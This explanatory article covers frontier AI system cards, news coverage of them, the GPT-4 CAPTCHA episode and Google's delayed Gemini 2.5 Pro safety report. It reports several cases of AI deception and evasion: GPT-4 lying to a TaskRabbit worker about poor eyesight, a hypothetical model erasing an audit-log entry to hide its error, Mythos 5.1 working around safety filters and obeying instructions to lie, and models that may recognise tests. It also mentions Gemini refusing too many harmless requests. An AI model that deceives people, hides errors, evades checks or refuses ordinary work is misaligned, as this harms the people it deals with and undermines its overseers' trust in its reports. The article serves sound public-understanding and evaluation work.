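# Public understanding of frontier AI: system cards, news coverage and public opinion

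## What a system card is and how it reaches the public

A system card is a public report in which an AI developer describes what a new model can do, how the developer tested it, what went wrong in the tests and what safeguards surround it. Developers usually publish the card when they release the model. The most closely watched cards cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-6 series and Google's Gemini. Few people read the cards. Most people learn about their contents from news stories and social media, or form a view of AI from whichever chatbot they use.

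Outsiders rely on the developer's account because the developer can see things they cannot. Customers of a closed model can send it text and read its replies, but they have no access to its training data or to a version without safeguards, and they cannot observe how it behaved inside the company before release. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic got this figure by monitoring the model's use inside the company, which outsiders could not have done.

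Anthropic also states that it ran most of the evaluations itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1, and the UK's AI Security Institute and the research organisation Apollo Research contributed to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But outside testers need the developer's permission to test a model before release, and readers of a card read their findings in the developer's own document. Models with open weights are a partial exception, because anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run their own tests.

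System cards developed from a much smaller document, the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes the model card as a short, readable document on what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. Meta then argued that risk arises in the whole product and not in the model alone, and published 22 system cards for general readers on topics such as how Facebook and Instagram rank posts. In March 2023, OpenAI used the same name for a very different document, a technical safety report on GPT-4. Anthropic adopted the term later, and one page of its documentation site lists its *Claude 3 model card* directly above a "Claude 3.7 system card". Google still uses "model card" for what OpenAI and Anthropic call a system card, so the name does not reliably indicate what a document contains.

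System cards have changed most in length. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the web forum LessWrong. The September card for version 5.1 is 212 pages long.

### The parts of a card

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Fable is available to the public with extra safeguards, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic divided the 212 pages on them as follows.

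| Part | Pages | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and contents list | 10 | Findings in brief |
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, model versions, outside testing |
| Catastrophic-risk evaluations | 31 | Weapons, automated AI research, the overall risk judgement |
| Cyber | 14 | Hacking ability and the filters against its misuse |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias |
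| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) and attacks on them |
| Alignment assessment | 49 | Deception, rule-breaking, honesty, ability to evade monitoring |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's statements about its own situation, signs of distress |
| Capabilities | 40 | Benchmark scores |
| Appendix | 7 | Interview questions, blocked websites |

These parts support claims of very different strength. The account of training takes up less than a page, and readers have to take it on trust. Anthropic lists the kinds of data it used (public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models) but gives no quantities. It says the model's knowledge ends in June 2026.

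To decide whether to release a model, Anthropic judges whether it crosses certain thresholds under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about catastrophic risk. The lower threshold for weapons, CB-1, applies to a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The higher one, CB-2, applies to a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as above CB-1 and below CB-2, though it acknowledged that nobody can be fully confident the model is above CB-1.

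No single score settles such a question, and informed readers can disagree with the answer. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, one of a long series of newsletter posts on system cards, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", and asked what higher number would have triggered the next biology threshold. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's verdict on CB-2 but disputed its verdict on automated research. In September, one of Anthropic's criteria for automated research had been that AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR had just estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3.

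The judgement draws on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do at its best. On a virology test that includes images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Biologists who worked with the model gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped them. Two of the chemists rated it about level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero. Anthropic used a version without safeguards for much of this work because refusals would have lowered the scores.

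Results of this kind show that the model can do at least this well on the test, but it is much less certain that the score carries over to a real laboratory. Anthropic plans to drop one of its tests, on evading the screening of DNA orders, because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work.

The alignment assessment examines how closely a model's conduct matches what its developer intends. Much of it consists of behaviour tests, which measure what a model tends to do in a given situation. Anthropic found, for instance, that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow an instruction to lie when it rates the harm as low. This finding describes how often the behaviour occurs under the testers' conditions. A comparison between two models on the same test is more reliable than either model's rate alone.

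Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. A benchmark score is mainly evidence of how a model ranks against others, and even the ranking depends on the test conditions. One condition is elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability with tools, instructions and repeated tries. Anthropic generally takes rival models' scores from their developers' publications or public leaderboards, so scores shown side by side may come from different set-ups. Scores also come out too high if the questions or answers were in the training data, a problem called contamination. Web search creates a similar problem because a model may find the answers during the test. For Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many academic subjects, Anthropic blocked websites listed in the system card, including archives, code-search tools and pages about the exam.

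Claims about safeguards describe the product more than the model alone. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) of Fable 5.1. How reassuring that is depends on how hard people searched for one. On Anthropic's own chatbot site, standing safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so testing the model without them makes it look less safe than most users would find it.

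### Capability evaluations and behaviour tests

News stories often confuse what a model can do with what it does. Suppose, for example, that a developer builds a mock company with a payroll system and an audit log. For a capability evaluation, testers tell the model to move money into a certain account without leaving a trace in the log. They give it the tools it needs and let it try 20 times, and it succeeds in 8. The testers now know that the model can do this if someone tells it to.

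For a behaviour test, the testers ask the same model to sort out last month's overtime, and they leave the password to the audit log in a file. In 3 of 1,000 runs, the model overpays somebody by mistake and then erases the entry. The testers learn that the model will occasionally hide an error without being told to, in a setting they built to make that easy. The headline "AI hides payments from auditors" would fit either result. Readers could not tell from it whether the model had followed an order or acted unprompted, and they would probably assume it had acted unprompted.

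Capability tests and behaviour tests also go wrong in different ways. A capability test makes a model look less capable than it is when the testers fail to draw out its full ability. A behaviour test misleads when the situation is too artificial, or when the model recognises the test and acts accordingly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its own argument that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The rate of 3 in 1,000 in the example does not estimate how often real payroll departments would have trouble, because the testers chose the situation.

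### What the developers publish

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release, and in 2026 it has published a new one every few weeks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1. The latest covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which the company released on 9 November.

OpenAI publishes its system cards on a dedicated website, each as linked web pages and as a PDF. The newest is the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026). OpenAI's cards are also long. In the GPT-6 Astra card of 3 September, the chapter on Preparedness, OpenAI's name for its work on catastrophic risks, begins on page 71, after nearly thirty pages on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning.

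In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) compared the documentation of five developers in late 2025. They found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations and Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 had the most detailed reporting on the whole system. Google's document for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data, architecture, sustainability and safety. The Grok 4.1 document from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk. Meta's document for Llama 4 gave more space to environmental footprint and fine-tuning.

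Mamirov and colleagues also scored 50 models for completeness. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%, while most other providers scored below 60%. Three language models assigned the scores by majority vote, using material found by a search tool. The scores measure whether a developer has covered a topic in some detail, not whether its tests were any good. Across all the models, the largest gaps were in reporting on deception, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety.

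Chinese developers have often published technical reports instead of system cards. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model mainly covers architecture, training and benchmark results. DeepSeek also released the model's weights, so outsiders could run their own safety tests. Mamirov and colleagues describe industry disclosure as largely voluntary, though California and the European Union now impose some duties on developers of the largest models.

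### Corrections, risk reports and launch posts

A card can change after release. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release, and the next day removed a quotation it had attributed to the new model but which came from an older one, Claude Opus 4.6. Two days after Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appeared, on 9 June, the company corrected several figures that showed the wrong model name.

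Anthropic also rewrote a more important passage. A reader had copied the original into *System Card*, a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, on the day of release. According to that version, Anthropic was limiting the model's usefulness for building rival frontier models, and users would not be able to see when this happened. By 11 June Anthropic had revised the text to describe a different safeguard, which hands such requests to an Opus model. This revision reflected a change in the product itself, so reports based on the first version accurately described an arrangement that Anthropic had since replaced.

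OpenAI keeps a change log for the GPT-6.2 card, and sometimes it publishes a new document instead of revising an existing one. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update to two existing models.

A risk report is a periodic public assessment of the dangers a developer's models pose, separate from any one release. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers all its models as of 15 July. In it, the company makes a series of numbered claims, for example that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The next system card then records how the new model changes this assessment.

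This division of labour can mislead a reader who has only the card. In the summary for Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic says this is because recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity testing had made it less certain, as it had already explained in the risk report. A reader who hasn't seen that report could mistake the rating for a finding about the new model.

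Launch posts present a product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) opens by claiming that the models are the world's most advanced for coding and knowledge work, and soon turns to a price cut of about 25% for typical use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) leads with two solved problems in black-hole physics and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, followed by speed and price. Both posts have a safety section, but a short section can hold very little of a system card. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, the launch post for the June models, gives the result of the automated alignment assessment in one paragraph. It reports a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8, and refers readers to the card for the rest.

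Both companies also publish material shorter than a full system card. Anthropic (2026) condenses each card into a summary table on its Transparency Hub. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* accompanies that model's card.

### The path to the public

Specialists usually read the system card and launch post first. The material then spreads through news stories and social media, which influence what people believe. The order varies, and all of this can happen within a day.

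Specialist readers do much of the close reading of system cards, and they choose which parts to cover. Mowshowitz (2026) published *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* four days after OpenAI's card, with the stated aim of covering what is new and important and skipping whatever looks as expected. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, covered only the biology tests on pages 7 to 22. Both choices are sensible for their readers, but a fault that persists from model to model probably gets less attention as a result than a smaller one that has just appeared.

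News stories use other criteria to select what to include. The 212-page system card for Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September. On the same day, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented the release as a possible new playbook, in which the developer must answer customers' complaints as well as offer a more intelligent model. The article covers prices near the top, including a 75% cut in the charge for information the model has already processed. This was useful to business readers, but the emphasis was much closer to that of the launch post than to that of the card, where the alignment assessment is the longest part.

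People on social media can share a single passage from a system card without the 300 pages around it, as they did on Hacker News with the passage about hidden safeguards. Many people see none of this and judge AI by their own experience with a chatbot, which may run on a model much less capable than frontier models.

Mistakes can arise anywhere along this path, and finding them takes three comparisons. Comparing a card with its coverage shows whether journalists accurately reported what the developer said. Checking the coverage against later evidence, such as incidents, repeat tests and the model's record in use, helps show whether the developer was right. Comparing survey answers with measured ability shows whether the public understands what AI can do. People who read only accurate stories may still be wrong if the stories they remember are about last year's models.

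## The GPT-4 system card and the CAPTCHA story, 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and published the model's system card as part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The card's best-known passage, five bullet points long, describes a test in which the model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots) by claiming to have poor eyesight. The testers concluded that the model was bad at acting on its own, but the story has since appeared in newspapers, on television and in at least one book, often as evidence of what GPT-4 could do on its own initiative.

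### The test in the system card

OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, early access to GPT-4. ARC wanted to know whether the model could replicate autonomously, that is, set up copies of itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. It then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money, could earn more, copy itself and make itself more robust.

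ARC also tested smaller tasks that such a project would involve, including a phishing attack on a particular person, hiding traces on a server, and using services like TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. In OpenAI's example of the TaskRabbit task, the model messages a worker to get help solving a CAPTCHA, and the worker asks half-jokingly whether it is a robot. The model, prompted to reason out loud, writes "I should not reveal that I am a robot" and decides to make up an excuse. It replies, "No, I'm not a robot. I have a vision impairment", and the worker provides the answer.

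Directly below the example, OpenAI reported that ARC had found the model "ineffective" at autonomous replication. In the card's overview, OpenAI wrote more cautiously that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of it. The caution was reasonable because ARC had tested only early versions and could not fine-tune them (train them further for the task). The released model could handle more text at once and solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgment of the released model would require ARC to test it and do its own fine-tuning.

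OpenAI also warned that the examples in the card were "cherry picked" to illustrate particular concerns. The CAPTCHA example is therefore a single incident and doesn't show how often GPT-4 would lie in the same position.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a follow-up report from ARC's team, supports the negative finding. The team built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks related to replication. The agents completed only the easiest ones. The team said these tests could not rule out success by the next generation of models.

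### Which steps the model took

ARC's evaluation team later published a log of the episode in *The TaskRabbit example*, after the excerpt had attracted more attention than the team expected. The log lets readers separate the model's actions from those of the people involved. During the test, researchers helped the model when it got stuck for reasons that seemed trivial, because they wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of models at the time. The test was therefore a generous evaluation of the model's capabilities.

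| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Decided that the model should hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid CAPTCHA-solving service | Researchers, in the opening instructions |
| Supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name, an email address and a debit card with $250 | Researchers |
| Wrote the job advertisement, offered $20 and picked a worker | Model |
| Typed, clicked and took screenshots in the browser | A researcher, following the model's commands |
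| Opened the 2Captcha account | Worker |
| Came up with asking the worker to solve a further CAPTCHA | A researcher |
| Wrote that request to the worker | Model |
| Wrote the false excuse about eyesight | Model |
| Solved two CAPTCHA images | Worker |

The model completed its task without telling the worker that it was human. The worker opened the account in about 15 minutes and asked only which email address to use. The model then tried to log in to check that the account worked, and met another CAPTCHA. It planned to delegate this one to another copy of itself, which presumably could not have seen the image either. A researcher deleted that plan and wrote new reasoning in its place, pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

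This hint is the most important omission from OpenAI's account. Many readers were struck by the idea that a machine faced with a test for humans would think of asking a human to take it. In this run, the researchers had already chosen to hire a person, and one of them had to suggest it again when the model tried a different approach.

The worker solved the first image, the site presented a second, and the worker then asked whether the customer was a robot. No one told the model how to answer, but the researchers had already given it a false human identity, Mary Brown, and the worker had called the customer Mary from the start.

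GPT-4's lie achieved less than most retellings suggest. The worker sent the second answer, but the model left a five-star review and a 10% tip before returning to the login page, and by then the CAPTCHA had timed out. The researcher ended the test rather than press the worker further, so GPT-4 never got into the account. OpenAI's account of the episode ends with the line that the human "then provides the results", which is accurate but gives the impression that the model got what it needed.

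### What the headlines left out

The story spread within days. Vice published Cox's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be 'Vision-Impaired' Human* in the week of the release. The New York Post followed on 17 March 2023 with *ChatGPT update tricks human into helping it bypass CAPTCHA security test*. Gizmodo ran a similar short item, *ChatGPT Impersonated a Blind Person to Fool a Taskrabbit*.

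All three headlines are right that the model deceived someone. None mentions the overall finding that GPT-4 was ineffective at what ARC was testing for. They also omit that the model had been assigned to hire a worker, although OpenAI had listed this among ARC's tasks. The Post and Gizmodo also named ChatGPT, the chatbot the public uses, but ARC had tested early versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI never deployed.

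Headlines have little room for any of this, so it is fairer to judge the articles, which varied. Cox reported the negative finding in the third paragraph from the end, but wrote near the top that the model had deceived a real person to get "what it wanted done", which attributed the researchers' wish to GPT-4. Business Insider also included the finding. Gizmodo left it out and reported little more than the lie.

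Reporters who had only the system card could not have described the researcher's hint, the simulated browser or the failed login, because OpenAI had not mentioned them. Some noticed that information was missing. Cox warned that the exact details of the experiment were unclear. PCMag's story of 15 March, which survives in a forum thread called *The robot apocalypse is nigh*, pointed out that OpenAI had not given the prompts or said whether researchers had helped.

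A columnist at TechCentral concluded that GPT-4 had come up with the idea of lying "all by itself". This was roughly right about the lie, but the system card did not contain enough information to establish it. Futurism wrongly reported that the testers had prompted the model to hide that it was a robot and to make up an excuse. Both ideas came from the model's own reasoning, but OpenAI's phrase "when prompted to reason out loud" is easy to misread in this way.

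The coverage overstated the result, and journalists can fairly be criticised for omitting or burying a finding that appeared directly below the anecdote. But the impression that GPT-4 had completed the whole task by itself came largely from OpenAI's summary.

### Mitchell's criticism and the reply

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, was among those who went back to ARC's account and objected to how people were telling the story. *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, a blog post that builds on her analysis, gives the model's "massive human support" as one of the main points. The log supports this, because without the researchers there would have been no TaskRabbit account, no working browser and no second request to the worker.

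Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) opens with the CAPTCHA test. In the essay, Mitchell argued more broadly that people credit language models with a drive to preserve themselves because the models use language so effectively. Nobody worries that a video generator will scheme to avoid being switched off, since it does not talk. The essay attributes the model's lie about poor sight to its training text. The internet is full of accounts of how hard CAPTCHAs are for people with poor sight, so a model trained on that text would be likely to produce this excuse.

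The best reply is that the deceptive message was real. The log shows that the researchers supplied a great deal, but the model supplied the lie. It first wrote that it should conceal what it was, then made up a plausible falsehood. The person who read it was a real worker who did not know about the experiment. ARC's team evidently came to see this as a problem. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* notes that stricter rules in later experiments required researchers to stop a run if the agent was about to deal with a person who had not consented.

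Explaining where the excuse came from does not make it harmless. *Half-Baked Thoughts On Whether We Should Fear AI*, a philosophical post published on Crooked Timber in July 2023, argued that what the model did was just as consequential whether or not it "really" lied. The post was more doubtful that such behavior would escalate. A being that truly plotted its escape might well go on to larger plots, it argued, but a system that imitates a small plot is less likely to go on to imitate a large one.

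Mitchell accepts part of this, warning in the Quanta essay that systems with access to a person's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". Both sides can accept that GPT-4 wrote a lie no one had asked for, and that such a lie can do damage. They disagree about whether it reveals anything about a model's own aims. The CAPTCHA test is very weak evidence on that question, because the researchers had supplied the aim.

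A later demonstration by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research provides somewhat better evidence that the lie was not a fluke. *GPT-4 Wouldn't Lie to Me . . . Would It?* describes how GPT-4 deceived its users in that demonstration without explicit instructions to do so. This proof of concept also shows only that the behaviour is possible, not how common it is.

Some critics have overcorrected. The *Ghost Stories* post states that ARC's staff directed the model to log in to the new account, but the log shows the model deciding to check it. Quanta corrected its essay four days after publication because the first version misdescribed how people had guided the model. The corrected version still says that the model forgot what it was doing halfway through, when it had actually made a different, probably useless plan.

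### Later retellings

Accounts further removed from the system card gave the model new motives. In May 2023 a writer for The Spectator Australia wrote that the chatbot had lied "to protect itself" as well as to solve a task, although the log shows no threat to the model. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, filed the episode under AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, although ARC had set the goal.

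*The Start Button Problem* (2025), a paper on human responsibility for AI, also repeats the story. It cites the test as a demonstration of generality and agency because, it says, GPT-4 devised its excuse autonomously. The paper does mention that ARC had not detected an ability to replicate or resist shutdown. Gary Rivlin's book *AI Valley*, quoted in the *Ghost Stories* post, calls hiring a worker and lying perhaps the "most frightening" of the behaviours OpenAI disclosed. A TIME passage in the same post is closer to the facts. It says that researchers had to nudge GPT-4 with a hint, and concludes that the best models of the day could not get far on their own.

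The historian Yuval Noah Harari probably brought the story to its largest audiences. According to Quanta, he told it on the American talk show *Morning Joe* in autumn 2024, on *The Daily Show* and in a New York Times op-ed. In the *Morning Joe* version, OpenAI gives GPT-4 CAPTCHAs to solve, the model fails, and it goes to find a human who can help. Harari concluded that AI could already "manipulate people", and a co-host called the example terrifying. But the researchers had told the model from the start that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire somebody.

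Quanta calls this version "wildly misleading" but also nearly identical to the one OpenAI published, and suggests that companies tell such stories because fear is good advertising. That may be part of the reason, but a company that wanted only to make its model look powerful had little reason to print "ineffective" directly below the anecdote. ARC's surprise at the attention suggests that the testers, at least, had not planned it. Harari also left out the card's statement that using TaskRabbit was one of the tasks ARC had set.

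ARC's team reported that the system card's description of these tests also inspired the author of Auto-GPT, an early program for running GPT-4 as an agent. The team thought someone would soon have built such a program anyway.

GPT-4's failures in 2023 don't show what current agents can do. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a human programmer about 4 minutes on METR's measure, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 and since surpassed, could complete tasks that take about 12 hours. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 also had the highest average score on *HLL* (2026), a benchmark of interactive CAPTCHAs, although it still made mistakes on some types of puzzle.

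## Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing safety report, 2025

The CAPTCHA story grew from a system card that omitted important details. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the world's most capable models, without a system card. For three weeks, the public could judge the model only by using it and by Google's benchmark scores. Google later disclosed that the March version had crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds for hacking ability.

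### Three weeks without a card

In Google's launch post of 25 March, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) called the model experimental and "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks". The post gave scores in mathematics, science and coding, and reported that the model led LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the answers they prefer. Developers and paying subscribers could use it immediately. Within days, according to TIME, Google opened it to hundreds of millions of free users.

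The post did not mention safety. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, a newsletter issue from the same week, explained why that mattered. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people make biological weapons. If Gemini was better than those models, it might carry the same risk, but nobody outside Google could tell whether it did or whether Google had tested for it.

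When a card is missing, outsiders lose much more information about a model's dangerous capabilities than about its ordinary ones. They can repeat many benchmarks and quickly find out whether the model writes good code, but testing whether it could help with a weapon takes specialists and often a version without safeguards. If the public version refuses to give such help, that shows only that the safeguards worked on that occasion.

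On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google had still not published the report on 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) covered its absence for Fortune in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Transformer and TechCrunch had already written about it. Nolan and Kahn also reported that Google would not say whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

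Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. The card has seven numbered pages, one of which is mostly a table of benchmark scores. Its safety results are five automated comparisons with an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, violations of Google's content policies in text had fallen by 3.6 percentage points, but Google did not give the rate itself. The main safety limitations Google named were that the model refused too many harmless requests and that its refusals could sound "preachy". Google listed tests for severe risks among its evaluations but gave no results from them.

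The next day, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the documentation "meager". Bankston thought its gaps suggested that Google had not finished its safety testing, but said Google might instead have finished and be withholding the results. Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had gone back on its commitments, and promised a fuller report once the whole model family was final.

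### What Google disclosed later

TIME reported that Google replaced the first card on 28 April with a 17-page version that included results on dangerous abilities. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated again on 9 May, gives separate results for the version released in March.

These tests follow Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Google sets alert thresholds well below these levels so that it has time to prepare. The March model reached none of the critical levels, but it reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift 1, which applies to a model that could cut the cost of serious cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. Google said it would test more often and speed up work on its safeguards.

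The main evidence came from 48 hacking challenges in which the model had to break into a simulated server and retrieve hidden information. The March model solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), published that summer, says a later version solved 7, 14 and 6. Google rated the hard challenges at the level of an experienced security professional. It gave the model between 30 and 50 attempts at each challenge and counted one success as a pass, so the scores are a poor measure of how reliably the model would succeed.

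The technical report also answered Transformer's question about weapons. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave detailed and sometimes potentially usable technical answers on biological, radiological and nuclear topics, but it did not consistently get people past the hardest steps. Google judged this to be below the critical level. That is fairly reassuring, though Google designed the test, set the threshold and graded the answers.

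It is still unclear whether Google knew about the hacking result when it released the model. In the April card, Google listed the framework tests among activities "held prior to release". The May card omits those words and says instead that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given Google confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. The spokesperson's statement of 2 April mentioned two other kinds of internal evaluation but not the framework tests. This evidence is consistent with Google having run the framework tests before release, but doesn't establish that it did.

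The delay also meant that the finding came out when the story was no longer in the news. When coverage resumed in August, TIME reported that the model had shown "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Fortune said only that a longer report had appeared. Neither article mentioned the alert threshold. News coverage was right that the document had been missing, but it understated its eventual findings about the model.

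### The "experimental" label and the promises

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company had not published a card because the model was an experimental release. According to TIME, Google releases such versions in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them, then publishes a card when the production version launches. This policy would be sensible for a small trial, but it is hard to apply to a model that Google had just given to all its free users.

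The explanation also has no basis in Google's earlier commitments, which make no exception for experimental versions. Google and six other companies made these voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the text. The companies agreed to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". A model was in scope if it was more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which the text defines as including GPT-4.

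The test is overall power, so Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have to lead on every benchmark to meet it. Google's own table shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead on a software engineering benchmark, by 70.3% to 63.8%, but Google was advertising a model that "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins".

Google's better defence was that the White House text set no deadline for the reports. They were to cover safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities where the results could responsibly be disclosed, and Google did eventually publish such results. Fortune therefore went a little too far in April when it stated that Google had reneged on its commitments, though the "apparent violation" in its headline was fair. The companies had, however, accepted that people should know what an AI system can and cannot do when they use it, and a report published weeks after people start using a model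 defeats much of that purpose.

The second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came out of a summit in Seoul. The UK government published them on 21 May 2024, though Fortune and TIME, writing in August 2025, dated the summit to February 2024. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies must assess a model's risks before deploying it and be publicly transparent about how they do this, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. Here too, the deadline applies to the assessment, not its publication.

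Google did worst on another Seoul promise, to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. The words "if at all" made this promise easy to keep. Google could have said that no government had tested the model before launch, but it declined to answer.

No one was responsible for judging whether companies had kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the White House text. The average score was 53%, and Google came third with 76.7%. The scores are based on what companies had published by the end of 2024, so they do not cover Gemini 2.5, and a company could lose a point for something it had done but not disclosed.

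The pattern within the scores helps explain the Gemini case. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk the commitments listed. Google likewise published plenty about Gemini 2.5 Pro's abilities at its March launch but nothing about its dangers. Wang and colleagues concluded that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor the promises or tell the public whether companies were keeping them.

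### The lawmakers' protest

In an open letter of 29 August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust". The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, and its online copy, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), now has 63 names. The parliamentarians rejected the "experimental" label and asked DeepMind to count any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timeline for future safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and say when they tested it.

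*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes DeepMind's reply that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI", the UK's AI Security Institute. Most readers would probably take this to mean that the institute had checked the model before its release. TIME asked further and learned that Google had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it on 25 March. Google also named three outside groups that had received the model, including Apollo Research. The public got a clear answer about government testing five months after launch, and only because journalists kept asking.

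The letter was itself selective, mentioning one "minimal" card but leaving out the longer version of 28 April and the technical report, both already public. Its complaint about the first month was sound, but someone who read only the letter would have thought Google was still withholding its results. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies but had focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

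### Other late and missing cards in 2025

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025 and published its system card 22 days later. The company said it had done rigorous safety testing before the launch. The delay was the same length as Google's but drew less attention, perhaps because Deep Research was a product built on a model rather than a new flagship model.

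In April, OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI did publish a report for its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI's reason fits the White House promise much better than Google's did, because the promise covered only models beyond the frontier. But a model behind the frontier can still be more dangerous than its predecessor. Kahn and Nolan noted that OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had shown some risks, though below the company's limits. Without a report, readers could not tell whether GPT-4.1 exceeded those limits.

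Meta did publish a card for Llama 4 that spring, but critics found it about as thin as Google's first one.

xAI released Grok 4 in July. On 29 August TIME wrote that xAI had yet to publish any safety report for it, and gave no explanation from the company. xAI's model card for Grok 4 carries the date 20 August 2025, so TIME's statement may already have been out of date. Even on that date, the card came more than a month after the model.

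### From promises to duties

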